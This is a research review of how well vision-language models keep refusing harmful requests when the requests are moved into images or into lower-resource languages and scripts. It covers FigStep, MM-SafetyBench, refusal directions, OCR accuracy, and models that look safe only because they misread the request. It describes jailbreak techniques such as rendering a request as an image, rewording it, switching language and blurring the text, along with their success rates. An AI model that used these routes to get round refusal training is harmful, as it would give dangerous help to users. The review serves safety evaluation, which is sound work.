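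Some of the missing refusals could also come from models not understanding the language, because the LLM judge counted garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, and scored 26.2% on a general knowledge test where guessing would give 25%, so it may not understand much Amharic. The knowledge test isn't conclusive, because Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili but refused 86.2% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones, which it could hardly do without understanding them. Still, it seems premature to conclude that Qwen recognizes harmful requests in Amharic but fails to refuse them.

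Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts reappeared in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using prompts that native speakers had corrected. The share was below 10% for nearly every pair of language and model, with the main exception being Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Prompts rewritten to fit the local culture gave similar results to literal translations, so cultural content doesn't seem to be the main problem.

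Harmful and harmless prompts can separate well even when the share is small, if scores vary little within each group. But for Swahili in Qwen2.5 the share was slightly negative, so harmful prompts scored a little lower than harmless ones on average. That conflicts with Aziz and colleagues, who found separation well above chance in every low-resource language. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the conflict, since one team used layer 16 and the other layer 15 in Qwen models of similar size. More likely explanations are differences in the prompts and in whether the direction came from English alone or from ten languages pooled. Oppong and colleagues didn't test the pooled direction on their prompts, which would have helped show which of these differences matters.

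Wang and colleagues disagree with Aziz and colleagues less than it first appears. Wang and colleagues' separation score uses every dimension of the activations, while Aziz and colleagues measure along a single line. Two groups of prompts can overlap in most dimensions and still be in the right order along that line. Both teams find that a direction from well-covered languages influences refusal in other languages, and that the signal is weaker where refusal fails. They differ on whether the weaker signal still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well enough to be useful. I don't think the evidence supports one answer for all models, since Gemma fits Aziz and colleagues' account much better than Qwen does.

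### What this predicts for a request in an image

Both papers use only typed prompts and models that accept only text, so any prediction from them about text in images is an extrapolation.

If Wang and colleagues are right, the refusal direction found with typed prompts should also control refusal of prompts written in images, provided the model reads the words and represents them much as it does typed words. Refusals would fail where the model represents harmful and harmless images too similarly. Aziz and colleagues' account suggests a different risk. A harmful request in an image might still score higher than harmless requests but score lower overall, as a harmful request in Swahili does.

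Together, two such shifts could lower refusal by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a model refuses 99% of typed English requests. If changing only the language or only the channel lowered refusal to 91%, changing both would lower it to about 64%. If the two 8-point losses simply added up, refusal would be 83%. The combined drop is larger because the first shift moves requests closer to the threshold, so a second shift of the same size pushes more of them across it.

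This doesn't fully explain the earlier Slovenian result from Derner and Batistič. The same calculation predicts that GPT-4.1 mini would refuse about 71% of Slovenian requests in images, but it refused 54%. Reading failures could explain the difference only if they caused nearly all of the off-target replies. Otherwise, putting the text in an image must have weakened refusal more in Slovenian than in English.

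Researchers with access to an open vision-language model could test this directly by computing the direction from typed prompts, then scoring harmful and harmless requests rendered as images in each language. Low scores that still clearly separate harmful from harmless requests would suggest that the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. Overlapping scores would suggest that it failed to read the text or to recognise the harm. The test needs harmless images because attaching even a blank picture can change how often a model refuses.

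## Does refusal survive when an English request moves from typed text into a picture?

Recent models mostly still refuse harmful English requests written in an image, but less reliably than when the requests are typed. In the most closely matched comparison, putting the request in an image raised the harmful-answer rate of three open models by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Derner and Batistič found a rise of 4 points for GPT-4.1 mini. The 2023 studies that first drew attention to the problem reported much larger increases, partly because they reworded the requests as well as moving them into images.

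### The first tests

Gong and colleagues' method, FigStep, rewords a harmful request, puts it in an image and adds a harmless-looking typed instruction. They tested it on six open models: two sizes of LLaVA 1.5, three versions of MiniGPT-4, and CogVLM. On the 500 SafeBench requests, the average harmful-answer rate was 44.8% for the original typed questions and 82.5% with FigStep. People judged the replies. The researchers sent each request five times and counted it as successful if any reply was harmful, so both rates are higher than a single attempt would give.

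CogVLM had the largest rise, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its typed rate was low mostly because it handled typed questions badly without an image. It often replied that the image didn't mention the subject instead of refusing. Without CogVLM, the average rise falls from 37.7 to 29.5 points. The version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 gives better evidence that refusals were lost. Its rate rose from 5.1% to 76.9% on seven of the ten topics. The other three topics were requests for expert advice, which it usually answered even when they were typed.

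A smaller test with 50 requests separates the effect of the image from the effect of the new wording.

| Request | LLaVA 1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Original question, in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep wording, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep wording, in an image | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Moving the original question into an image lowered the harmful-answer rate in two models and raised it slightly in the third (by four requests out of 50). Moving the FigStep wording into an image raised the rate by 32 to 82 percentage points, so the image's effect depended heavily on the wording. Gong and colleagues think that a direct question triggers safety training more easily, even in an image. But they don't report refusals separately, so some of the low rates could reflect off-target answers rather than refusals.

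Liu and colleagues tested twelve models on MM-SafetyBench, which puts only a key phrase in the image. The smaller LLaVA 1.5 model gave harmful answers to an average of 41.0% of typed questions and 71.5% of questions with the phrase in an image. With a generated picture of the same thing and no words in the image, the rate was 45.4%, so the written words raised it much more than the picture did.

The effect was larger for clearly harmful requests than the average across all 13 scenarios suggests. Five of the scenarios concern politics or legal, financial and health advice, and about 88% of the model's answers to those questions already counted as unsafe when the questions were typed. In the other eight scenarios, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11% with typed requests to 55% with images. The typed question also has to change to refer to the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate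 the effect of moving the request into a picture.

IDEFICS, one of the twelve models, appeared safe because it tended to produce irrelevant text. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model explicitly refused.

### Keeping the words the same

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, reused MM-SafetyBench but moved the whole instruction into the image without changing its meaning. The harmful-answer rate rose by 3.74 points for a Qwen model, 7.93 for an InternVL model and 9.30 for a LLaVA model. Each increase is averaged over four baselines, which are the typed question alone and the typed question with each of MM-SafetyBench's three image types. Because three of these baselines already include an image, and two of them have the key phrase in it, the typed question alone is the best baseline for measuring the effect of moving a request from text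 into an image.

The table shows the rise in percentage points, with averages by type of scenario calculated from the published results for each one.

| Model | Four baselines | Typed only, all 13 scenarios | Typed only, eight harmful scenarios | Typed only, five on advice and politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.7 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 7.9 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 22.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 9.3 | 13.9 | 9.4 | 21.1 |

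More than half of the 11.6-point average rise comes from the scenarios on advice and politics, where a commercial assistant might reasonably answer with a disclaimer. For clearly harmful requests, the average rise is about 8 points, and InternVL has the smallest rise, not Qwen. The models already gave harmful answers to between 19% and 46% of these requests when they were typed.

Misreading the text in the images is an unlikely cause, since it should lower the harmful-answer rate. Smaller models from the same three families also transcribed English passages shown as images almost perfectly, but those passages were harmless, so the test doesn't show how well the models read the harmful requests.

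The typed-only baseline doesn't control for the extra caution that even a blank image can cause. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with a simple line drawing, and a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmless requests by 29 points. If the models Lee and colleagues tested also became more cautious when given any image, the rendered words must have weakened refusal by more than the measured 11.6 points. However, attaching an image makes some models less cautious.

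Refusal also depends on the text typed alongside the image. Li and colleagues tested ten models on harmful text in images. The models refused 61% to 100% of the time when the typed query was neutral, but only 10% to 60% when it was a harmless question. Some of those lower rates may be appropriate, because it can be right to answer a harmless question about a picture of harmful text. When the typed request was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the image.

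Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025), in *Text2VLM*, moved only the harmful words of each prompt into an image and left the rest typed. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA 1.6 and VILA 1.5 on four sets of harmful prompts, covering cyberattacks, hate speech and medical harm, and on one harmless control set. All four models refused less often when the harmful words were in an image. Refusals dropped most on the medical prompts, because the models had often refused those when typed. On some of the other sets, they had refused so few typed prompts that refusals could not fall much further.

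The models also understood noticeably fewer harmless prompts when key words were in an image, compared with nearly all of them when typed. The smaller VILA model did worst. For harmful prompts, Downer and colleagues counted a prompt as understood if the model either refused it or gave a relevant answer. Refusals fell among these understood prompts too, so the increase in off-target answers doesn't fully explain the drop.

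The method has some weaknesses. The pipeline shortened prompts longer than 200 characters before making the images, so the wording wasn't always the same. A human check of 80 prompts found that the pipeline had left some harmful words in the typed part in a quarter of cases, which probably made the measured effect smaller. The study also didn't include any closed commercial models.

### Why refusal gets weaker

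The simplest explanation is that developers trained the language model to refuse typed requests and then attached a vision encoder without further safety training. MiniGPT-4's developers, for example, trained only the projector between the vision encoder and the language model. The language model, Llama 2, was unchanged and still refused most clearly harmful typed requests, but it complied when the reworded request came through the encoder. The VLGuard results described earlier also fit this explanation, since training on a small set of images made LLaVA 1.5 refuse every rendered request in one test.

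A lack of safety training with images can't be the whole explanation. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 26% of the original questions when they were put in images, so something else was limiting harmful answers, possibly refusal that carried over from typed text. Qwen2.5-VL did receive safety training with images, but it still became less safe when Lee and colleagues moved the request into an image.

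A second explanation is that the model represents text in images differently from typed text, so it recognizes harmful requests less reliably when they are in images. Gong and colleagues compared the activations for harmful and harmless questions on three topics. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups of activations were clearly separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when FigStep rendered them as images. They judged this from two-dimensional plots, which can hide separation in other dimensions. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped even when the questions were typed.

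*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) makes a more careful comparison by keeping the typed text identical and changing only the words in the image, so that one version is harmful and the other harmless. The model paid little attention to the words in the image, and its activations for the two versions were hard to tell apart. Adding a typed safety reminder didn't solve the problem.

Refusal probably works in partly the same way for typed text and images. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), adding a refusal direction computed from typed prompts made Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse unsafe images more often. At some layers it also made them refuse safe images. This supports the idea of a shared refusal mechanism, but the experiment used natural pictures and didn't test rendered text.

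Models treat typed text and text in images differently even when nothing harmful is involved. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), six models followed harmless instructions almost perfectly in either form. But when a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, they followed the typed one between 2 and 300 times as often, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues found the opposite preference when a passage contradicted what a model believed. On each of two datasets, nine of 13 models were more likely to accept the passage if it was an image. Models therefore don't always give images less weight. Lower weight would also be an odd explanation for weaker refusal, because it should make a model less likely to carry out a request in an image.

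A third explanation is that working out hard-to-read text takes attention away from judging whether the request is harmful. Song, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, which found that models refuse harmful requests in images less reliably when the text is harder to read, even if they can still make out the words. But the result would look much the same if unclear text produced a weaker signal of harm, with no competition for attention. Either explanation could help account for failures on difficult images, but not for why refusal sometimes drops with large black letters on a white background.

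### Does better reading lead to more refusals?

Ren and colleagues argue that strong text recognition makes a model more resistant to harmful requests in images, but their evidence is mixed. The table shows their results for FigStep images. The last column gives the possible range for q, the chance that a model refuses a request it has understood. Soft and partial refusals count as refusals here, although a partial refusal still gives some help.

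| Model | Outright refusal | Soft or partial refusal | Off-target | Full answer | Range for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 50% | 26% | 2% | 22% | 76–78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 18% | 22% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 8% | 42% | 2% | 48% | 50–51% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% | 6% | 84% | 4% | 12–75% |

InternVL and Qwen can both transcribe the images accurately, and both refused outright more often than LLaVA, which can't. InternVL's results fit the claim that reading the text accurately protects a model from complying, but Qwen also gave the most full answers, so a model can read a harmful request accurately and still comply. We can't conclude much from Llama's 4%, because Llama hardly ever engaged with the request. The four models also differ in their safety training, so even a consistent pattern wouldn't show that reading ability was the cause.

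InternVL's result and the finding about legibility can be reconciled with the idea that poor reading keeps a model safe if a model needs less information to answer a request than to refuse it. In the earlier illustration, a typed harmful request scores 4.5 on the refusal direction, and the model refuses anything above 3. Suppose the score of a rendered request is proportional to how much of its meaning reaches the language model, and the model can attempt an answer once it has 40% of the meaning.

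| Share of meaning that gets through | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | Off-target answer |
| 50% | 2.25 | Harmful answer |
| 90% | 4.05 | Refusal |

In this example, the model is most dangerous when it picks up between 40% and 67% of the request's meaning. As its reading improved, the harmful-answer rate would first rise and then fall. Reading ability would therefore look like a risk in a study of models that read very badly, and like a protection in a study of models that read fairly well.

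LLaVA, which picked up only fragments of the text, seems to belong in the middle range because only 2% of its answers were off target. InternVL would be near the top. Qwen fits only if it has a higher threshold for refusing, which is plausible given the differences in safety training.

Song and colleagues saw weaker refusal for text that models could largely transcribe, so "partial reading" must mean more than missing letters. A model may be able to copy out a sentence when asked but represent its meaning only weakly while composing an answer. A transcription test would then overestimate how much of the meaning is available to trigger a refusal.

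If this account is right, a model could be less safe in a script it reads moderately well than in one it can't read at all.

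## How well do models read Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and lower-resource scripts in images?

The best recent models can read most Chinese, Arabic and Hindi text that is clearly printed. Many others misread Arabic and Hindi badly, and no model in the widest test could read more than about thirty scripts. All of these tests used harmless text, so refusals did not affect the results.

### What makes a script hard

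Arabic letters join up, and most change shape depending on where they fall in a word. Several differ only in their dots, and writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels. Text runs from right to left, except for numbers, which run from left to right. Urdu adds letters and usually appears in a slanting style with no level baseline. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) found that models usually recognised Arabic script as Arabic but still confused its letters.

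In Devanagari, Bengali and Gurmukhi, most vowels are signs attached above, below or beside a consonant. In Hindi कि ("ki"), the sign for "i" stands to the left of the "k", although it comes second in speech and in typed text. Consonants can also merge into conjuncts, such as क्ष, which combines क and ष but looks like neither. Devanagari and Bengali have many conjuncts, while Gurmukhi has few. A vision encoder has to recover the consonants and any vowel sign from one combined shape.

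Chinese characters are not joined, but there are thousands of them and they are dense. *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists 6,097 Chinese characters with an average of 12.5 simple features each, such as strokes and dots, compared with 2.25 for the 26 English letters. Models tend to replace rare characters with common ones that look similar. When Kargaran and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which characters were in each image, the share of Chinese sentences it read almost perfectly rose by more than 20 percentage points.

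Training data affects how well models read a script more than visual complexity does. On the complexity scale that Gao and colleagues use, Chinese scores 10.0, Arabic −1.5, Hungarian −1.6 and English −2.7. Yet models read Chinese better than Hungarian, and they read Arabic much worse than Hungarian. The scale rates characters one at a time, so it probably misses the difficulty of Arabic's joined letters. Gao and colleagues credit the good Chinese results to plentiful training data. Many other scripts have little data, and even synthetic training images are harder to vary because there are few fonts. Google's font library has 1,907 Latin font families, but the median for the 148 least-covered scripts in *GlotOCR Bench* is one.

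### Accuracy by script

The usual measure of reading is the character error rate:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong characters in the model's transcription, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the length of the true text. For example, the Arabic words خبر ("news") and حبر ("ink") differ by one dot. A model that reads the first as the second makes one error in three characters, an error rate of 33%. If the word is part of a 60-character sentence that the model otherwise reads correctly, the error rate is only 1.7%, even though the mistake changes the sentence's meaning.

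Kargaran and colleagues count a sentence as almost perfect if its error rate is 5% or less. They scored each transcription in four ways, including one that removes accents and similar marks, and kept the best result, so their figures slightly overstate accuracy. The table shows the share of almost perfect sentences for five of the 14 models they tested, using clean images. The nine well-covered scripts include Arabic, Chinese and Devanagari.

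| Model | Latin | Nine well-covered scripts | Other 148 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2% | 39.7% | 0.3% |

The last column is a poor guide to performance on Bengali or Gurmukhi, because it gives them the same weight as ancient scripts such as Linear B. But it does show how models handle unfamiliar scripts. On average across all scripts, 68% of transcriptions were in the wrong script and only 6% were blank. A model shown Gujarati, for instance, may write Devanagari. It could then answer the text it invented, which would be one source of off-target answers.

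*IndicVisionBench* (2025) gives separate results for ten Indian languages. Llama 4 had a character error rate of 9% in Hindi, 11% in Punjabi, 13% in Bengali, 45% in Malayalam and 89% in Odia. It got a larger share of words wrong, 27% in Hindi and 34% in Punjabi, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. Specialised text-recognition tools can read Odia better. *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* (2026) reports an error score of about 26% in Odia for one such tool, Surya, against 87% for Llama 4.

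Even recent models that read English well can read Hindi poorly. Singh (2026), in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, scored ten systems from 0 to 100 on how closely their output matched the true text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.2, but GPT-5.5 scored only 58.5, the same as an older text-recognition tool. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, scored 75.2.

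Arabic results depend heavily on the kind of document. *KITAB-Bench* (Heakl, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) tested 8,809 samples, including tables, charts and handwriting, and found that vision-language models beat older tools by an average of 60% on character error rate. That advantage disappeared in *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), which used 1,334 lines from historical manuscripts. With vowel marks ignored, a Qwen model had an error rate of 70.4%, compared with 69.2% for the older tool Tesseract. A model tuned for Arabic reached 167.2%, which is possible because added characters count as errors. A safety test with neatly printed Arabic is therefore weak evidence of how models handle requests in difficult handwriting.

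### Typed and rendered questions in ten languages

A model can fail on Arabic in an image because it can't read the text or because it is weak in Arabic. Gao and colleagues built a test set called PM4Bench to separate these two causes. It has the same content in ten languages. The main task has 1,730 college-level multiple-choice questions about pictures. A model receives each question either as typed text with the picture attached or as a single screenshot of both.

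PM4Bench also has a reading test, with 20 lines of words that shrink from font size 40 to size 2. The words are unrelated, so the model gets little help from context. The score is 40 minus the font size of the first line with an error, so a model that fails on the top line scores zero.

The table shows averages calculated from the results for the 11 models in the first version of the study, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and several Qwen and InternVL models.

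| Language | Correct, typed | Correct, in an image | Drop (points) | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.1% | 34.0% | 4.0 | 23.6 |
| Chinese | 33.2% | 28.2% | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| Russian | 31.8% | 26.1% | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Czech | 32.6% | 27.6% | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| Korean | 32.9% | 24.4% | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Hungarian | 30.8% | 25.0% | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Vietnamese | 29.4% | 23.1% | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Serbian | 31.4% | 25.2% | 6.2 | 4.5 |
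| Arabic | 32.6% | 20.4% | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Thai | 29.9% | 19.7% | 10.2 | 0.3 |

The models did as well on typed Arabic as on typed Czech, but they lost more than twice as many points in Arabic as in Czech when the question was in an image. Russian and Serbian were both in Cyrillic, yet the reading scores were 12.4 for Russian and 4.5 for Serbian, so script isn't the only factor. Familiarity with the language probably helps a model recognise its words. PM4Bench doesn't include Hindi or any other Indian language.

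A later version of the study tested newer models, which lose less accuracy when questions are in images. Averaged over the ten languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 80.2% of typed questions and 78.5% of questions in images correctly. GPT-5 answered 72.9% and 69.0% correctly.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether difficulty reading the text in images causes the differences between languages. When they gave five models the typed text alongside the screenshot, accuracy rose in all five. The rise closed the gap with typed questions in four models and about half of it in GPT-5. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the variation between languages (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) fell from 21.8% to 4.2%. This is good evidence that most of the lost accuracy comes from difficulty reading the text.

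Their other evidence is weaker. For most models, reading scores correlated above 0.5 with scores on other tasks across languages, but with only ten languages a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. They also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to read synthetic images of text, which raised its accuracy on questions in images from 34.9% to 40.8%, but its accuracy on typed questions rose even more, from 38.6% to 46.8%. Better reading therefore can't be the whole reason it improved.

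### Where reading ability comes from

A model can learn to converse in Hindi without learning to read it in pictures. The developers of PALO and Maya, two open multilingual models, added languages mainly by translating English training text about pictures. The pictures stayed the same, so they probably contained little Hindi or Bengali writing. In *IndicVisionBench*, both models had character error rates of at least 98% in those two languages. Llama 4, which Meta trained on text and images together, had rates of 9% and 13%. Llama 4 is also far larger, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training images.

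Centurio, a study of training mixtures in 43 languages, provides better evidence. Gao and colleagues report that it found models need images of non-English text both in initial training and in the later stage that teaches them to follow instructions.

Qwen3-VL's developers took this approach on a large scale. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the projector, on data that already includes text-recognition examples. Later stages train the vision encoder, projector and language model together. Earlier Qwen models supported ten languages besides Chinese and English, and the team added 29 more. They created about 30 million synthetic images of multilingual text and collected over a million real ones. Most of the ordinary captioned pictures still came from Chinese and English sources.

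A model can officially support a language without reading it reliably. Even in the nine well-covered scripts, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed only about two-thirds of the clean sentences almost perfectly.

### Transcribing a text and understanding it

The formula for harmful answers uses r, the chance that a model reads and understands a request. A transcription test measures only part of that. PM4Bench allows a rough estimate of r from harmless questions. Suppose a model answers the questions it can read in images as accurately as typed ones (T) and guesses on the rest, with a success rate of g. Its accuracy on questions in images is then

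V = rT + (1 − r)g

which gives

r = (V − g) / (T − g)

An example question in the study has nine options, so g is about 11%. The next table applies this to some of the first 11 models and compares the estimates with the share of questions each model transcribed correctly.

| Model and language | Transcribed | Correct, typed | Correct, in an image | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B, English | 73.6% | 42.4% | 36.2% | 80% |
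| InternVL2.5-78B, Chinese | 75.4% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 51% |
| InternVL2.5-78B, Arabic | 0.6% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 11% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, Korean | 70.0% | 33.9% | 17.3% | 28% |
| QVQ-72B, Arabic | 39.7% | 46.1% | 38.1% | 77% |
| QVQ-72B, Thai | 15.7% | 45.6% | 31.5% | 59% |

InternVL understands typed Arabic almost as well as typed English but can hardly read Arabic in an image. If it gave few harmful answers to Arabic requests in images, poor reading would be the most likely explanation.

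Transcription accuracy can also overestimate how well a model understands text in images. InternVL transcribed Chinese slightly better than English, but putting questions in images reduced its accuracy much more in Chinese than in English. Qwen2-VL transcribed 70% of the Korean questions, yet its answers were little better than guesses. Song and colleagues' results for hard-to-read text also suggest this gap between transcription and understanding.

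By contrast, QVQ, which reasons at length before answering, seems to have understood many Arabic and Thai questions that it couldn't transcribe correctly. A missing mark can make a transcription wrong but leave the question clear enough to answer. A strict transcription test would therefore underestimate how many harmful requests such a model can act on.

These estimates are approximate because the number of options varies between questions, models can lose marks for answering in the wrong format, and English words in some pictures may give a clue. Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis on 399 questions whose pictures contain no English and found the same overall pattern.

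One of their training experiments more directly separates reading text from using it. They trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with rewards only for accurate transcription. Its reading score rose from 1.5 to 8.1, but its accuracy on questions in images fell from 34.9% to 26.7% because the training had cut short its reasoning.

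## Does a low rate of harmful answers in Hindi, Bengali or Punjabi mean that the model refuses?

A low rate of harmful answers often does not mean that the model refuses. Malik and colleagues put harmful requests in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu into images, and the open model PALO gave harmful answers to at most 4% of them. But it almost never refused, and nearly all its replies failed to address the request. *MLingualFC* (Makwana, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when Qwen2.5-VL received Punjabi text in images. In Hindi, however, Gemma-4 read the images well enough to give harmful answers to 60–74% of them.

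### PALO and PARROT in twelve languages

PARROT, like PALO, is an open model built on a language model of about seven billion parameters and made multilingual late in training. PALO covers ten languages and PARROT six. Malik and colleagues tested both on their translations of MM-SafetyBench, along with Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data throughout training. They ran each test three times and used GPT-4.1 Nano to judge the replies.

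With typed requests, the two older models, PALO and PARROT, gave harmful answers 24% to 33% of the time in well-covered languages such as English, Spanish, French and Chinese, but PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. The gap was wider when requests were rendered as images. Rates in English reached 35% for PALO and 39% for PARROT, while PALO's rates in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu were between 0% and 4%. PALO would look safer in Urdu than in English if judged only by how often it gave harmful answers.

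PALO's refusal rate was close to zero for rendered text in Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi, and more than nine in ten of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. This is the main evidence for what Malik and colleagues call safety-by-failure, where the model misses the request instead of rejecting it.

The published replies fail in several ways. When the researchers typed a question in Hindi about evading tax without getting caught and attached a black image, the model described a large black dog and gave advice on how to catch it. It had apparently understood that someone wanted steps for catching something. In Urdu, it only repeated that the picture contained a large black image. When the image was a generated street scene with a key phrase below it, the model replied once in Russian that the image contained no text. In a Turkish reply, it said that the text read "tax evasion" and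 then described a bus.

In the Turkish reply, the model reported the phrase correctly, so it had read the text. It then failed either to connect the phrase with the instruction or to determine the next step. Safety-by-failure therefore describes an outcome that can have several causes. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a given failure began in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model.

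Liu and colleagues described much the same problem in 2023, when they introduced MM-SafetyBench. They gave three reasons why a model might look safe without being safe: it is too reluctant to answer without more detail, it misreads the image, or it follows instructions poorly. Röttger and colleagues call such models "safe by accident".

Low rates of both harmful answers and refusals don't show that a model can't read, because they set only a minimum for r in the earlier formula. PALO could have read every Hindi request and replied with nonsense, but its failure to transcribe harmless Hindi and Bengali text in *IndicVisionBench* makes that unlikely. Together, the two studies are good evidence that PALO's low rates for these languages in images come mainly from poor reading. For Urdu, there is no equivalent reading result, so the evidence is limited to the printed replies and the low refusal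 rate.

Counting off-target answers can also change how languages compare. In *TukaBench*, an African language's resource level didn't clearly predict either its harmful-answer rate or its off-target rate. Igbo had many more off-target answers than Chichewa, although both were in the lowest resource tier. When the researchers added the two rates together, the total was higher for lower-resource languages. This total is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't explicitly refuse, so it can't fall just because the model stops understanding the requests.

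### What happens when the typed question is in English

In the main test, the typed question and the text in the image were in the same language. Malik and colleagues also paired the same foreign-language images with a typed English question, and harmful-answer rates rose in several languages.

They conclude that the model could follow the text in the image once it understood the typed instruction. If so, the vision encoder can't be the only weak point. PALO and PARROT receive the same picture whichever language the question is in, so asking in English can't have made the letters clearer. The models must already have been able to read some of the foreign text, and the original low rates of harmful answers partly reflected trouble with the typed question.

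Someone might photograph a Hindi notice and ask about it in English. A test that pairs Hindi images only with Hindi questions would underestimate how often the model gives harmful answers in that situation.

However, the English question alone could also have raised the rate. Only the key phrase is in the image, and some of the typed questions still reveal the purpose, such as getting something across a border undetected. A model that understood such a question could give a harmful answer by guessing the missing phrase. Malik and colleagues describe their typed questions as harmless, but they don't say how much of the original wording they kept.

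Pairing the English questions with blank images or meaningless characters would help show whether the model reads the text in the images. If the harmful-answer rate still rose, the typed question would be the cause. A rise only with the real text would mean that the model had read at least some of it.

### Does Qwen3-VL refuse in every language?

Malik and colleagues present Qwen3-VL as evidence that safety-by-failure is avoidable. They argue that the model reads and understands harmful text in many languages and refuses. With rendered text, it gave harmful answers 5% to 16% of the time, depending on the languages of the question and the image, and refused 4% to 21% of the time.

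Those refusal rates are higher than PALO's but too low to show consistent refusal. Even if the highest harmful-answer rate and the highest refusal rate occurred in the same combination of languages, they would total only 37%. At least 63% of the replies, and possibly as many as 91%, were therefore neither harmful answers nor refusals.

Some of those replies may be reasonable, because many MM-SafetyBench questions don't require a refusal. The table groups the benchmark's 13 scenarios by what counts as a safe reply under Liu and colleagues' original rules.

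| Type of question | Questions | Share | Safe reply under the original rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful (eight scenarios) | 972 | 58% | Contains nothing harmful |
| Legal, financial or health advice (three) | 406 | 24% | States a lack of qualifications and warns of risks |
| Political lobbying and government decisions (two) | 302 | 18% | Declines to take part |

A useful answer to a health question could count as safe if it includes a warning, without counting as a refusal. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) used only eight of the 13 scenarios, because even text-only models did poorly on the others.

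These categories can't account for all the replies, though. Suppose that every question about advice or politics got a reply that was neither harmful nor a refusal. That would explain 42 of the 63 percentage points. The other 21 points would have to come from the clearly harmful questions, where at least 36% of replies would be neither. Qwen3-VL can't have refused more than about 36% of those questions either, even if it saved all its refusals for them. (Giving each scenario equal weight instead of each question changes these figures only slightly.)

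The judge's criterion for refusals may explain some of the rest. Liu and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it begins by refusing, for example with an apology. A reply that starts by explaining that a purchase is illegal would be safe, but might not count as a refusal. If Qwen3-VL often answered like that, it rejected more requests than its refusal rate suggests.

Qwen3-VL might also have described, transcribed or misread the text in the image. The 8-billion-parameter version misread many clean sentences in *GlotOCR Bench*, so reading errors probably explain part of the low rate of harmful answers. The published rates don't separate polite objections from transcriptions or irrelevant descriptions.

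Malik and colleagues told the judge to count repetitive or meaningless text as safe. This is a sensible way to count harmful answers, since such text does no harm, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model used good judgement or failed to understand the request.

The rule for scoring irrelevant replies can change the results a great deal. Under the original rules, the political questions require a refusal and the advice questions require a disclaimer, so a model that gave only irrelevant replies would have a harmful-answer rate of about 42%. If the judge instead counted irrelevant replies as safe, the same model's rate would be zero. PALO's rates of 0% to 4%, with almost no refusals, suggest that the judge's scoring was closer to the second approach.

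Because so many replies are unexplained, we can't use the formula to estimate q, the chance that Qwen3-VL refuses a request it has understood, with much precision. If the model understood every request in the combination with the fewest refusals, q would be 4%. If its highest refusal rate and lowest harmful-answer rate occurred in the same combination, and it understood only the requests it refused or answered harmfully, q would be 81%.

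Even a refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the request. Models in *TukaBench* refused many harmless prompts, often close to half, perhaps because they reacted to individual words that sounded unsafe. Malik and colleagues didn't test matching harmless requests in images, so their results can't show how many of Qwen3-VL's refusals were reactions to such words.

The typed results better support one part of their argument. Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to 3% of typed requests in English, 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali, which reverses the order seen in PALO. A model can hardly give a useful harmful answer to a request it hasn't understood, so Qwen3-VL must have understood at least some of the Hindi and Bengali requests and failed to refuse them. The higher rates are also evidence that its refusal is weaker outside English.

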